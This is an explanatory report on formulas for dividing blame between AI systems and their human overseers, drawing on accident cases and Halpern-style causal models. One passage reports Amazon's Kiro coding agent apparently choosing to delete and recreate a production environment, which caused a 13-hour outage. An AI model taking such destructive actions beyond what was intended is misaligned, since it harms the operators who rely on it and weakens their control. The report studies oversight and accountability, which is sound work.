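# Graded responsibility measures for dividing blame between human overseers and AI systems

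## What is divided when blame is divided?

A graded responsibility measure is a formula that gives each party to an outcome a number, usually between 0 and 1, for how responsible that party is. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, applied theirs to elections, a firing squad and a doctor whose prescription kills a patient. Such formulas can now also be used when an AI system does most of a job, a person oversees it, and the two together harm someone, to decide how much of the blame belongs to the person. The measures give different answers, partly because they do not all measure the same thing. Causing a harm, having the job of preventing it, deserving blame for it and owing money for it are different matters, and it is easy to misread a number for one as a number for another.

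Here, the *overseer* is whoever approves, rejects or can stop what an AI system does. The *developer* is the organisation that builds the system, and the *deployer* is the one that puts it to use and sets the overseer's working conditions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires oversight by natural persons for high-risk systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system, and intervening when their judgment, a set criterion or the law calls for it, to reduce the risk of harm. They also warn that a bad arrangement can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the power to do it, which is close to what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

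### In the loop and on the loop

When an overseer is *in the loop*, the system does its part, then stops and waits for approval. An overseer *on the loop* watches while the system carries on, and may stop it. Forkast, a news site, lists loan underwriting and large financial transactions as typical uses of approval gates, and content moderation and fraud detection as typical uses of monitoring. Arize, a software vendor, notes in *What Is Human-On-The-Loop?* that a gate limits the whole system to the pace of its human reviewers. Monitoring scales better, but it works only if the supervisor has the time and visibility to catch a problem before it matters.

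For blame, the difference between an overseer in the loop and one on the loop is roughly that between an act and an omission. An overseer in the loop who misses an error has approved it, usually in a record that names them, while one on the loop has failed to step in.

People also move from one position to the other. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, needs the user's approval for each action by default, but users can turn this off. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had changed how they oversaw the agent rather than stopped overseeing it.

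In the sessions studied in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each human prompt triggered about ten agent actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. By August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

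Most businesses are probably well behind that. Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that firms' AI use drops at weekends about as sharply as their ordinary card spending, and concluded that employees still start and supervise most of that use. The weekly pattern is decent evidence that people are at work while the AI runs, but weaker evidence that they check its output.

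### Four ways of being responsible

In a 1968 story by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart about a drunken sea captain who lost his ship, the word "responsible" changes meaning from one sentence to the next. Johnson retells the story in her encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* to separate Hart's senses of the word, and Porter, Ryan and colleagues adapt his list of senses to AI systems in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023).

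*Role responsibility* is the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as a captain's duty to passengers. *Causal responsibility* means only having been a cause, so a storm can have it too. *Moral responsibility*, in the sense that matters for blame, means that others may rightly resent what someone did and ask for an apology or a punishment. *Legal liability* means that the law can punish someone or make them pay. Porter and colleagues assume that an AI system can be a cause and have tasks, but cannot deserve blame or be liable.

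An example from Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, shows that a person can have one of these kinds of responsibility without the others. A guest is walking down your hall when a child runs into him so hard that he stumbles and breaks your Ming vase. He helped cause the breakage but is not to blame for it. The example can be extended. If you had asked a second guest to watch the vase, and she did so as well as anyone could, she had only a role responsibility for it. If a museum had lent you the vase on condition that you pay for any damage, you would be liable even though you neither touched it nor did anything wrong. The law has many such arrangements. Johnson's example is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm a defective product does even if it took every possible care.

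On Porter and colleagues' account, nobody deserves blame for an outcome unless they helped cause it, but helping to cause it is not enough. This matters for reading the formulas, because a number calculated from a causal model primarily measures causation. Chockler and Halpern call one of their two quantities "blame", but they say that both leave out the agent's intentions and the alternatives the agent had, which a moral verdict seems to need.

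### Control and knowledge

On the usual account, blame requires control and knowledge as well as causation. Duff's guest is not to blame because he had no control over where he fell. A guest who opens a door onto a vase that someone has only just put behind it is not to blame because he did not know it was there. Porter and colleagues require that the person had a practical possibility of not causing the outcome and could foresee it reasonably well. For blame in the strict sense, they also require that the person fell short of a duty or an ordinary standard of care.

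The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets out one standard reading of control, that the agent could have done otherwise. Most philosophers distinguish control from knowledge, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, but a few, including Alfred Mele and Neil Levy, treat knowledge as part of control. The minority view has some merit for overseers. An overseer who may reject any recommendation but cannot tell the bad ones from the good can stop a bad one only by chance, and it would be odd to call that control over the harm.

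Philosophers dispute how much the knowledge condition demands. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* includes among the candidates full awareness that one's conduct is wrong and the mere capacity to be aware of what makes it wrong. Chockler and Halpern's example falls between the two. A doctor prescribes a drug to a patient with high blood pressure, and the drug kills her. He is fully a cause of her death, but if he had no idea of the side effect, perhaps nobody should blame him, unless a doctor ought to have known of it. In legal argument, what he ought to have known is often what counts. Their formula therefore takes as input an *epistemic state*, meaning the situations the agent thinks possible and a probability for each, and the user has to choose between the agent's actual state and the one the agent should have had.

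Duff adds a distinction between being answerable and being to blame, which suits approval records well. If I drive into your parked car, I am *answerable* for the damage, meaning that you may demand an explanation before you know whether I was at fault. Whether I am to blame depends on my answer. I may have swerved to avoid a child, or the steering may have failed on a car I had maintained properly. An overseer who has approved a harmful recommendation is likewise answerable for it, and "I had under a minute and no means of telling" may be a good answer. Porter and colleagues expect that such answers will often be only partly good, so the person bears some of the fault but not all of it. A graded measure might help in those cases.

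### The claims case

To make the measures easier to compare, this report applies them to one invented case from here on. A health insurer uses an AI agent to sort claims. The agent makes 600 recommendations a day, half to deny and half to pay, and none takes effect until a human reviewer approves it. The reviewer is therefore in the loop, and the insurer is the deployer. One in 100 recommended denials is wrong, and when the reviewer approves a wrong denial, a patient goes untreated.

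The reviewer follows the agent's recommendation 98% of the time and departs from it at random, so a departure is no more likely when a denial is wrong than when it is right. An eight-hour day allows 48 seconds per recommendation, and a check that short catches almost no wrong denials. A careful check catches 80% of them but takes 12 minutes, so a reviewer who did nothing else could complete at most 40 a day.

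On an average day, then, three of the 300 denials are wrong. What becomes of them depends on how the reviewer works:

| Way of working | Hours needed per day | Wrong denials stopped per day | Wrong denials approved per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick look at everything | 8 | 0.06 | 2.94 |
| Careful check of 40 denials picked at random, the rest approved unread | 8 | 0.32 | 2.68 |
| Careful check of all 300 denials | 60 | 2.40 | 0.60 |

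The 0.06 in the first row is pure luck: 2% of three, or one patient about every 17 working days. In the second row the 40 checks cover 13.3% of the denials, so they meet 0.4 wrong ones a day and catch 80% of those. A whole day of diligence reduces the harm by about 9%. The third row would take seven and a half reviewers. (The reviewer also turns down about six payments a day. The case leaves aside what follows from that and counts only the one kind of harm.)

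The reviewer clearly has a role responsibility here, though perhaps not a fair one. Porter and colleagues hold that a duty should be achievable with the abilities and support a person has. A duty to stop every wrong denial fails that test because it would take 52 more hours a day than the reviewer has, whereas a duty to check forty denials properly is achievable. The reviewer's control is also limited, since they could have checked any given denial carefully but not all of them. Their knowledge is limited too, because a reviewer who has seen the error rate knows that about three patients a day will go untreated but not which ones.

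### But-for causes in a causal model

A standard tool for the causal part of the question is the *structural causal model*, a set of variables and equations used to calculate what would have happened if a variable had been different. Chockler and Halpern divide the variables into *exogenous* ones, whose values come from outside the model, and *endogenous* ones, whose values follow from the equations. They consider only models in which no variable influences itself through others, so the exogenous values uniquely determine the endogenous ones.

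For a single claim in the claims case, three endogenous variables are enough:

- A = 1 if the agent recommends a wrong denial, and 0 otherwise
- H = 1 if the reviewer approves the recommendation, and 0 otherwise
- Y = 1 if the patient wrongly goes untreated, and 0 otherwise

Outside circumstances, such as the state of the file and the reviewer's workload, fix A and H. The equation for the harm is

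Y = A × H

so that Y is 1 only when A and H both are. No equation makes H depend on A, and that is a substantive claim about this reviewer, who approves wrong denials as readily as right ones. For a reviewer who checks with care the model would need such a link, because approval would then depend on whether the denial is wrong.

Chockler and Halpern write [H ← 0](Y = 0) for the counterfactual statement that Y would be 0 if an outside action set H to 0. One tests it by replacing the equation that normally determines H with the constant 0, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and solving the model again.

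A *but-for cause* is an event without which the outcome would not have happened, with everything else unchanged. In a wrong denial that went through, A = 1 and H = 1, so Y = 1 × 1 = 1. If H had been 0 and A still 1, Y would have been 1 × 0 = 0, so the reviewer's approval was a but-for cause. If A had been 0 and H still 1, Y would have been 0 × 1 = 0, so the agent's recommendation was also a but-for cause.

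Both pass the test, which cannot rank them. Porter and colleagues accept this. They count anyone who was a cause as causally responsible, and deliberately take no position on which cause mattered most. The graded measures are attempts to settle that question.

The but-for test is also too broad. If the model includes a variable for the insurer's decision to use the agent, that decision passes the test too. For this reason, lawyers commonly treat the test as a first step, then ask which causes were close enough to the harm to count.

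The but-for test also fails when a harm has a backup cause. In an example that Chockler and Halpern take from the philosophical literature, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have smashed the bottle, so by the but-for test her throw did not cause the breakage. Similarly, suppose a later automatic rule at the insurer would have denied the claim whatever the agent and the reviewer did. Changing A or H alone now leaves the patient untreated, and so does removing the rule alone, since the reviewer has already approved the denial. By the but-for test, none of the three caused the harm. Halpern and Pearl's definition of an *actual cause* handles such cases by also testing whether the harm depends on the candidate cause under permitted changes to other variables. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility depends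 on how many changes are needed to produce that dependence.

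## Why do overseers get blamed for AI failures?

Under the but-for test, the reviewer and the agent in the claims case both cause a wrong denial, and neither counts for more. After real accidents, however, people usually single out one cause, often whoever was at the controls. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that this person can end up with far more blame than their control over the system justifies. Her metaphor comes from cars, whose front ends crumple in a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the human takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

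Elish, an anthropologist, uses official accident reports, later histories and press coverage to compare what the operators could know and do with what others blamed them for. She offers no new theory of why the accidents happened. She studies public perception, mostly in the United States, rather than legal liability, though she expects perception to influence liability.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In Elish's account, the accident began when two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that draws heat from the reactor's cooling circuit. The automation worked as designed, shutting down the reactor and starting a backup water supply. But the backup water could not get through because someone had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier.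 A relief valve had also opened to release pressure and then jammed open, and cooling water drained out through it.

Nothing in the control room showed the operators that the test valves were closed. The automated system received readings of the cooling-water level, but the control room did not display them, so the operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full. With alarms going off, they concluded that the system had too much water and shut off the remaining backup pumps. The reactor then went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its uranium core melted.

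Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident mainly to human error. An Associated Press story on the regulator's findings mentioned only at the end that the plant's design made it hard to control. The presidential commission found systemic problems but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

The accident might well have been minor if the operators had acted differently. But it might also have been minor if they had had an accurate water gauge, or if the plant's managers, who had known about the clogging for weeks, had shut the reactor down to fix it. Headline writers picked only one of these but-for causes, the operators' actions at the control panel.

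### Air France 447

In 2009 an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The plane's computers normally override any pilot input that would make it stall. But ice blocked the airspeed sensors, which the autopilot needed, and the plane switched to a mode in which the pilots had control without stall protection. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down.

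Two features of the design made recovery harder. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. The stall warning stopped once the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

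French investigators named a combination of causes, including the system's feedback to the pilots and the pilots' training. American news coverage focused on the pilots. CNN did not mention until the second half of its story that Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

This case is weaker evidence of misplaced blame than Three Mile Island. Elish herself grants that the pilots had enough knowledge and time to recover, but she objects to the position they were in. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated planes rather than flying them. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counted as working correctly if it gave the pilot a specified time to take over, so only the pilot could be at fault in a failed handover.

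Elish also gives a counterexample, in which the press blamed the computer. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. A software error made it report that it had delivered no dose when it had, so technicians gave another. Elish points out that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and that the technicians had only patients' reports of pain to tell them that something was wrong. At Three Mile Island and on the Airbus, the operators did know that something was wrong. Blame may therefore fall most easily on people who, like most overseers of AI systems, have only partial control but enough to be faulted for failing to intervene.

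### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018 a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car, which was driving itself. She was an overseer on the loop, there to watch the road and take over if necessary. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board. The last six seconds went as follows:

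| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding her earlier movements at each change | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
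| 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds its first alert about the danger and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as she takes over | Starts to steer |

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, and otherwise left the emergency to the human. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, which could interfere with Uber's equipment. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

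Vasquez's conduct was bad too. She was looking down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and glanced there 23 times in the last three minutes. She streamed a television show on her personal phone throughout the trip, against company rules. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, probably enough to avoid or soften the crash.

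An attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash, and so would the Volvo's automatic braking if it had been switched on. The crash therefore had at least two but-for causes, or very nearly. The NTSB nevertheless ranked them, naming Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the *probable cause* and listing Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. A commentator on the website Visual Expert objects that this conclusion contradicts the board's own analysis of how badly people monitor automation. That goes a bit too far, since a particular driver can neglect the job even if people in general are poor monitors. But the but-for test provides no basis for putting the driver's lapse above the company's. The board also says it does not intend to assign fault or blame, which readers can easily miss when a newspaper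 reports the "probable cause".

Only the driver faced criminal charges. Polk (2019), a neighbouring county's attorney who took the case because the local prosecutor had a conflict of interest, found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part in a one-page letter that gave no reasons. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

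NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), a public radio report, describes both sides' arguments at the hearing. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that Uber should share the blame for leaving her without a second employee in the car. The defence also maintained that she had been looking at work messages on a company phone while the show played on her personal phone, on the passenger seat. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her, but in both accounts she was not watching the road.

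Uber's employee got a criminal record, while the company paid settlements to Herzberg's family. It agreed one with her husband and daughter ten days after the crash, according to Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022), and later settled with her parents and son.

### Why the blame lands on the operator

The operator is usually the last person who could have stopped the harm, and the easiest to see. Tempe police released video from inside the car, and television stations replayed the clip of Vasquez looking down and then gasping. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash, but there was no similar footage of that decision. Elish observes that "human error" generally means the operator's error, although designers and managers are human too.

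Operators also tend to have more formal authority than real control. A US aviation rule makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the final authority over it. The rule has stayed the same for decades, while autopilots have taken over most of the flying. Carmakers have used similar language. In 2015 Elon Musk described Tesla's Autosteer as almost good enough for drivers to take their hands off the wheel, but insisted in the same statement that they could not give up responsibility. Formal authority makes it easy to justify blaming operators, because others can always point out that they were allowed to intervene.

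The operator may also be the easiest party to sue. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) applies Elish's idea to medicine. A *liability sink* is a clinician who absorbs the legal liability for an AI system's errors despite having had little control over them. The obvious person for a patient harmed by a bad recommendation to sue is the doctor who acted on it. Suing the software's developer means arguing about code that neither patient nor doctor has seen. Doctors seem to expect to be blamed, though this isn't evidence of how courts rule. One psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* predicted that if a doctor trusted the machine and a patient died by suicide, it would still be "the psychiatrist's fault".

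The word "sink" is misleading about who pays when the overseer is an employee. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making* acknowledges that a clinician's employer will usually pay for the clinician's negligence. But it argues that a lawsuit still harms the clinician professionally and personally, and that the arrangement gives software companies little reason to make their products safer than profit requires. The Tempe case followed much the same pattern. The law sometimes holds the manufacturer responsible too. In 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot.

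### "User error" at Amazon

A more recent dispute involves Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had a 13-hour interruption to one of its systems the previous December, after engineers let Kiro make changes. According to the newspaper, whose report Reuters summarised the same day, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper relied on four unnamed people, and TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that AWS has never made its internal report public.

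Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and "not AI". It said the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". According to The Decoder, the company also said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. In PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, a spokesperson added that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, and that users configure what it may do.

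The two sides disagree more about which fact to call the cause than about the facts themselves. Neither denies that Kiro was involved or that the permissions were too broad. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a digest of the coverage, adds that Kiro's changes normally need sign-off from two people, but that Kiro had its operator's permissions. If all this is right, both the permissions and Kiro's choice were but-for causes.

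Amazon's best argument is that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. But how much the agent's choice mattered depends on how likely that was. An engineer with the same excessive permissions might never have considered deleting the environment, in which case the agent's choice made a large difference. Outsiders can't determine how likely it was without the internal report.

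"User error" is also an odd description when the user is an Amazon employee running an Amazon tool on Amazon's systems. The company later added safeguards including mandatory peer review for production access, which is the organisation's responsibility to impose, not an individual engineer's. The case resembles Elish's examples in that the explanation Amazon chose clears the technology of blame, though its statement names no engineer and nobody is known to have suffered as Vasquez did.

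### Scapegoat or careless overseer?

This evidence does not show how common moral crumple zones are. Elish picked well-known accidents in which she thought the pattern appeared, and she says that not every automated system produces it. Her method leaves out failures that operators caught in time and those for which a company quietly took the blame. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to take every incident of some defined kind, score the operator's control without knowing who was blamed, and then compare the scores with the blame assigned. Experiments could also test the idea by varying the operator's control and asking people to assign blame.

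Shifts in press coverage are also ambiguous. Wired describes attention moving from Uber to Vasquez after police released records showing she had been streaming television. That shift fits Elish's crumple zone account, but ordinary reporting on the records would have produced it too. The Tempe police chief's early statement that Uber "would likely not be at fault" is better evidence for Elish's view, because it came before anyone had examined the phones or the software.

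A useful test is to imagine another trained person in the overseer's place, with everything else unchanged. If the harm would probably have happened anyway, the overseer is a poor target for blame. Choosing the replacement is difficult. A perfectly attentive driver would probably have saved Herzberg, but the NTSB also found that people are very poor at watching for automation failures and get worse as the automation becomes more reliable. Vasquez had driven that route in autonomous mode 73 times. Wired reports that Google tried having its own employees supervise self-driving cars in 2013 and gave up within weeks, after they typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept.

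A typical safety driver, then, would have become somewhat inattentive. Uber rarely checked on its operators, yet it caught 18 of them breaking the phone rule in under a year. But probably few would have become as inattentive as Vasquez. Flavio Beltran, whom Uber had fired for taking a photo on the job, told Wired that her conduct was "going above and beyond not doing your job".

Some other evidence helps to tell the cases apart:

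- What the overseer could see, and when. The operators at Three Mile Island had a misleading gauge. Vasquez had a clear view of a lit road, though no alert until it was too late.
- Who set the working conditions, and what they knew. Five days before the crash, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division emailed executives urging them to put a second operator back in each car.
- Whether the overseer broke a rule that they could realistically have kept. Not watching television is such a rule. Staying fully alert for hours, alone, in a car that almost never needs help probably isn't.
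- What happened to everyone else who contributed.

The last of these matters because an overseer can be both careless and a scapegoat. Vasquez neglected her job, and she was also the only person prosecutors charged. Calling her a scapegoat means saying that she took other people's share of the blame as well as her own, and supporting that claim requires some idea of how large her own share was.

In the claims case, the replacement test gives a figure. Suppose the reviewer watches television all day and approves every denial unread, so all three wrong denials go through. The most diligent reviewer in the same job, carefully checking 40 denials a day, would still have let through 2.68 on average. The reviewer's neglect therefore accounts for 0.32 wrong denials a day, or about 11% of the harm. In Tempe, by contrast, a driver who watched the road would probably have prevented all of the harm.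 If the insurer held this reviewer responsible for all three untreated patients, it would be using the reviewer as a crumple zone, even though the reviewer really was negligent.

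## How is a degree of responsibility calculated?

Showing that an overseer took more than a fair share of the blame requires a measure of how much the overseer's own action mattered. Chockler and Halpern propose one such measure, the *degree of responsibility*. Their *degree of blame* averages it over the situations the overseer thought possible. Both start from Halpern and Pearl's test for an actual cause.

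### Actual causes

Let X = x be the candidate cause, such as Suzy's throw, and let φ be the outcome, such as the bottle breaking. M is the causal model and u the outside circumstances. The notation (M, u) ⊨ means that whatever follows is true in that model under those circumstances, and ∧ and ¬ mean "and" and "not". In the version of the definition that Chockler and Halpern use, X = x is an *actual cause* of φ if it meets three conditions:

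- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. The candidate cause and the outcome both really happened.
- AC2: One can split the endogenous variables into two groups, Z and W, with X in Z, and find values x′ for X and w′ for W such that both of these hold:
  - (a) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w′]¬φ. With W set to w′, changing X prevents the outcome.
  - (b) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w′, Z′ ← z*]φ for every selection Z′ of the other variables in Z, where z* stands for their actual values. With W set to w′ and X left as it was, the outcome still happens, even if one puts any of the other variables in Z back to their actual values.
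- AC3: X = x is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would pass. Otherwise "Suzy threw and sneezed" could count as a cause.

AC2(a) relaxes the but-for test by letting you change some other things first. AC2(b) limits how far you can relax it, and the example of the two rock-throwers shows why that limit is needed.

In the simplest model of their story, ST is 1 if Suzy throws, BT is 1 if Billy throws, and BS is 1 if the bottle shatters. One rock is enough, so

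BS = max(ST, BT)

Suzy and Billy both throw. To test whether Suzy's throw is a cause, we put BT (Billy's throw) in W and set it to 0. The bottle then breaks only if she throws, so her throw is a cause. By the same test, Billy's throw is also a cause, even though his rock never touched the bottle. The model treats the two throws identically because it has no variable for whose rock reached the bottle first.

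Chockler and Halpern's better model adds SH, for Suzy's rock hitting the bottle, and BH, for Billy's rock hitting it while it is still intact:

SH = ST

BH = BT × (1 − SH)

BS = max(SH, BH)

Suzy's throw passes as before. To test Billy's, we set ST to 0. If he doesn't throw either, the bottle survives, so AC2(a) holds. But AC2(b) requires the bottle to break when he does throw, even with BH at its actual value, which is 0 because his rock didn't hit anything. With ST = 0, BT = 1 and BH = 0, the bottle stays whole, so the test fails. Billy's throw doesn't pass under any other way of splitting the variables, so only Suzy's throw is a cause.

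The degree of responsibility therefore depends on the causal model. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) regards this as a strength, because people who agree on the definition can then argue about which model describes the events better, as lawyers already do.

### Counting the changes

If X = x is not a cause of the outcome, its degree of responsibility is 0. If it is a cause, the degree is

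1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of variables in W that one has to move away from their actual values to make AC2 hold. A but-for cause needs no such changes, so k = 0 and the degree is 1.

Chockler and Halpern's main example is an election in which 11 people choose between Mr. B and Mr. G. Suppose Mr. B wins 11–0. No single vote decided the outcome, since changing one leaves him ahead 10–1. But if five of the other voters had chosen Mr. G, the result would have been 6–5, and any one of Mr. B's remaining supporters could have reversed it. So k = 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If Mr. B wins 6–5, each of his six voters could have reversed the result alone and has a degree of 1, while the five who voted for Mr. G have 0. If he wins 8–3, two votes must change before a single vote can decide the outcome, so each of his voters has a degree of 1/3. In a 1001–0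 win, each voter has a degree of 1/501.

Suzy's degree is less stable. In the simple model, her throw matters only if Billy's is removed, so k = 1 and her degree is 1/2. In the better model, we can hold BT at 1 and BH at 0, their actual values. Whether the bottle breaks then depends on Suzy's throw without any changes, so her degree is 1. But this requires us to imagine that Billy, who never misses, throws at an intact bottle and misses. Chockler and Halpern let the modeller rule out such settings as unreasonable, which returns her degree to 1/2.

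The degree can be read as a measure of how close the outcome came to depending on one action. Chockler and Halpern say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They also recommend the measure to engineers as a check on fault tolerance, because changing a component with a degree of 1 would be enough to change the outcome. This use seems to me better founded than any moral one.

### From responsibility to blame

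The degree of responsibility takes for granted that we know what happened and how the world works. A person about to act may know neither. A doctor may be unsure whether a patient has high blood pressure, which is a fact about the circumstances, and also unsure what a drug does to such patients, which is a fact about the causal model. Chockler and Halpern call a model together with its circumstances a *situation*. The agent's epistemic state gives each possible situation s a probability Pr(s), and the degree of blame is the expected degree of responsibility:

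db = Σ Pr(s) × dr(s)

The sum is over the situations the agent thinks possible before acting, and dr(s) is the degree of responsibility the action would have in situation s after the agent performed it.

Suppose ten excellent marksmen fire at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle held live bullets and nine held blanks, and nobody knew which was which. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. But each of them, when he fired, thought there was a one-in-ten chance that his was the live rifle, so each has a degree of blame of

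1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10

The two numbers can be at opposite ends of the scale. A marksman who is wrongly certain that he has blanks can have a degree of responsibility of 1 and a degree of blame of 0, and one who is wrongly certain that he has the live bullets can have the reverse.

The average can also combine different degrees of responsibility. Suppose Suzy thinks four situations are equally likely. If the bottle is already broken, her throw has degree 0. If Billy throws so hard that both rocks hit at once, her throw has degree 1/2. If her rock hits first, or if Billy doesn't throw, her throw has degree 1 in either case, provided we allow the odd setting in which Billy misses. Her degree of blame is then (0 + 1/2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5/8.

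The doctor who had never heard of the side effect has a degree of blame of 0 relative to his actual epistemic state, because the drug doesn't kill in any situation he thinks possible. A lawyer for the family would reply that the side effect is well documented, so he should have measured the patient's blood pressure. Relative to what he would then have known, his degree of blame is high. Both calculations are trivial, and the lawyer's main task is to persuade the court that the second epistemic state is the right one to use.

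Blame can also be calculated from a third state, that of someone looking back. In another example from Chockler and Halpern, Joe sprays insecticide on his cornfield, which raises the chance that a neighbour catches a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs the neighbour $300, so the expected cost of spraying is 10% of that, or $30. Suppose the neighbour then catches a cold. Of every 30 people who catch one after the spraying, 20 would have caught it anyway, so the chance that Joe's spraying caused this one is 1/3. His degree of blame is now 1/3 and the damage, calculated the same way, is $100, although he has done nothing more. According to Chockler and Halpern, different legal theories have used each of the three states: what the agent believed, what the agent should have believed, and what people could conclude afterwards.

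### Halpern's revised definition

The original definition of cause allowed too many hypothetical scenarios. Suppose a prisoner can die in two ways. B can shoot him, but only if A has first loaded the gun, or C can do both the loading and the shooting alone. In fact, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C kills the prisoner. Under the original definition, A's loading is a cause of the death, because we may consider a scenario in which B shot and C did not. Halpern and Pearl tightened AC2(b) in 2005 to exclude this case, but philosophers found other counterexamples.

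Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, went further and replaced AC2 altogether. AC1 and AC3 stay as they were, and the new condition is:

- AC2(m): There is a set W of endogenous variables, with actual values w, and a different value x′ for X such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ.

Under the revised test, one may hold other variables at their actual values but not change them. If changing X then prevents the outcome, X = x passes. AC2(b) is no longer needed, because holding variables at their actual values cannot create spurious effects. The revised test is also easier to compute.

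Suzy's throw is tested with BH frozen at 0, because Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. In that case, the bottle would have survived without her throw. No similar freeze makes the outcome depend on Billy's throw. Most people would explain the case in much the same way.

An awkward consequence of the revision is that when two people's actions are each enough for the outcome, as in the simple rock model, neither action is a cause. Changing one throw while the other stays as it was makes no difference. The cause is the pair of throws, and each throw is only *part of a cause*. In a survey talk, also titled *Actual Causality*, Halpern suggests that when people ordinarily speak of a cause, they typically mean a part of a cause in this technical sense. He also proves that but-for causes count as causes under all three versions.

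Since a cause may now consist of several events, the degree of responsibility needs a new formula. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, set it out as

1/k, where k = |X| + |W|

Here |X| is the number of events in a cause that includes the action, and |W| is the number of variables one has to freeze. One picks the cause and the frozen set that make k smallest. An action that is not part of any cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. The degree of blame is still the expected degree of responsibility.

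The voting examples give the same degrees as before. At 11–0, any six votes together form a cause, because changing all six would have reversed the result and changing fewer would not. No other votes need to be frozen, so k = 6 and each voter's degree is 1/6. At 6–5, one vote is enough and the degree is 1. Alechina and colleagues apply the same count to omissions. If a plan needs n tasks and a team performs none of them, the n omissions together cause the failure, and each has a degree of 1/n.

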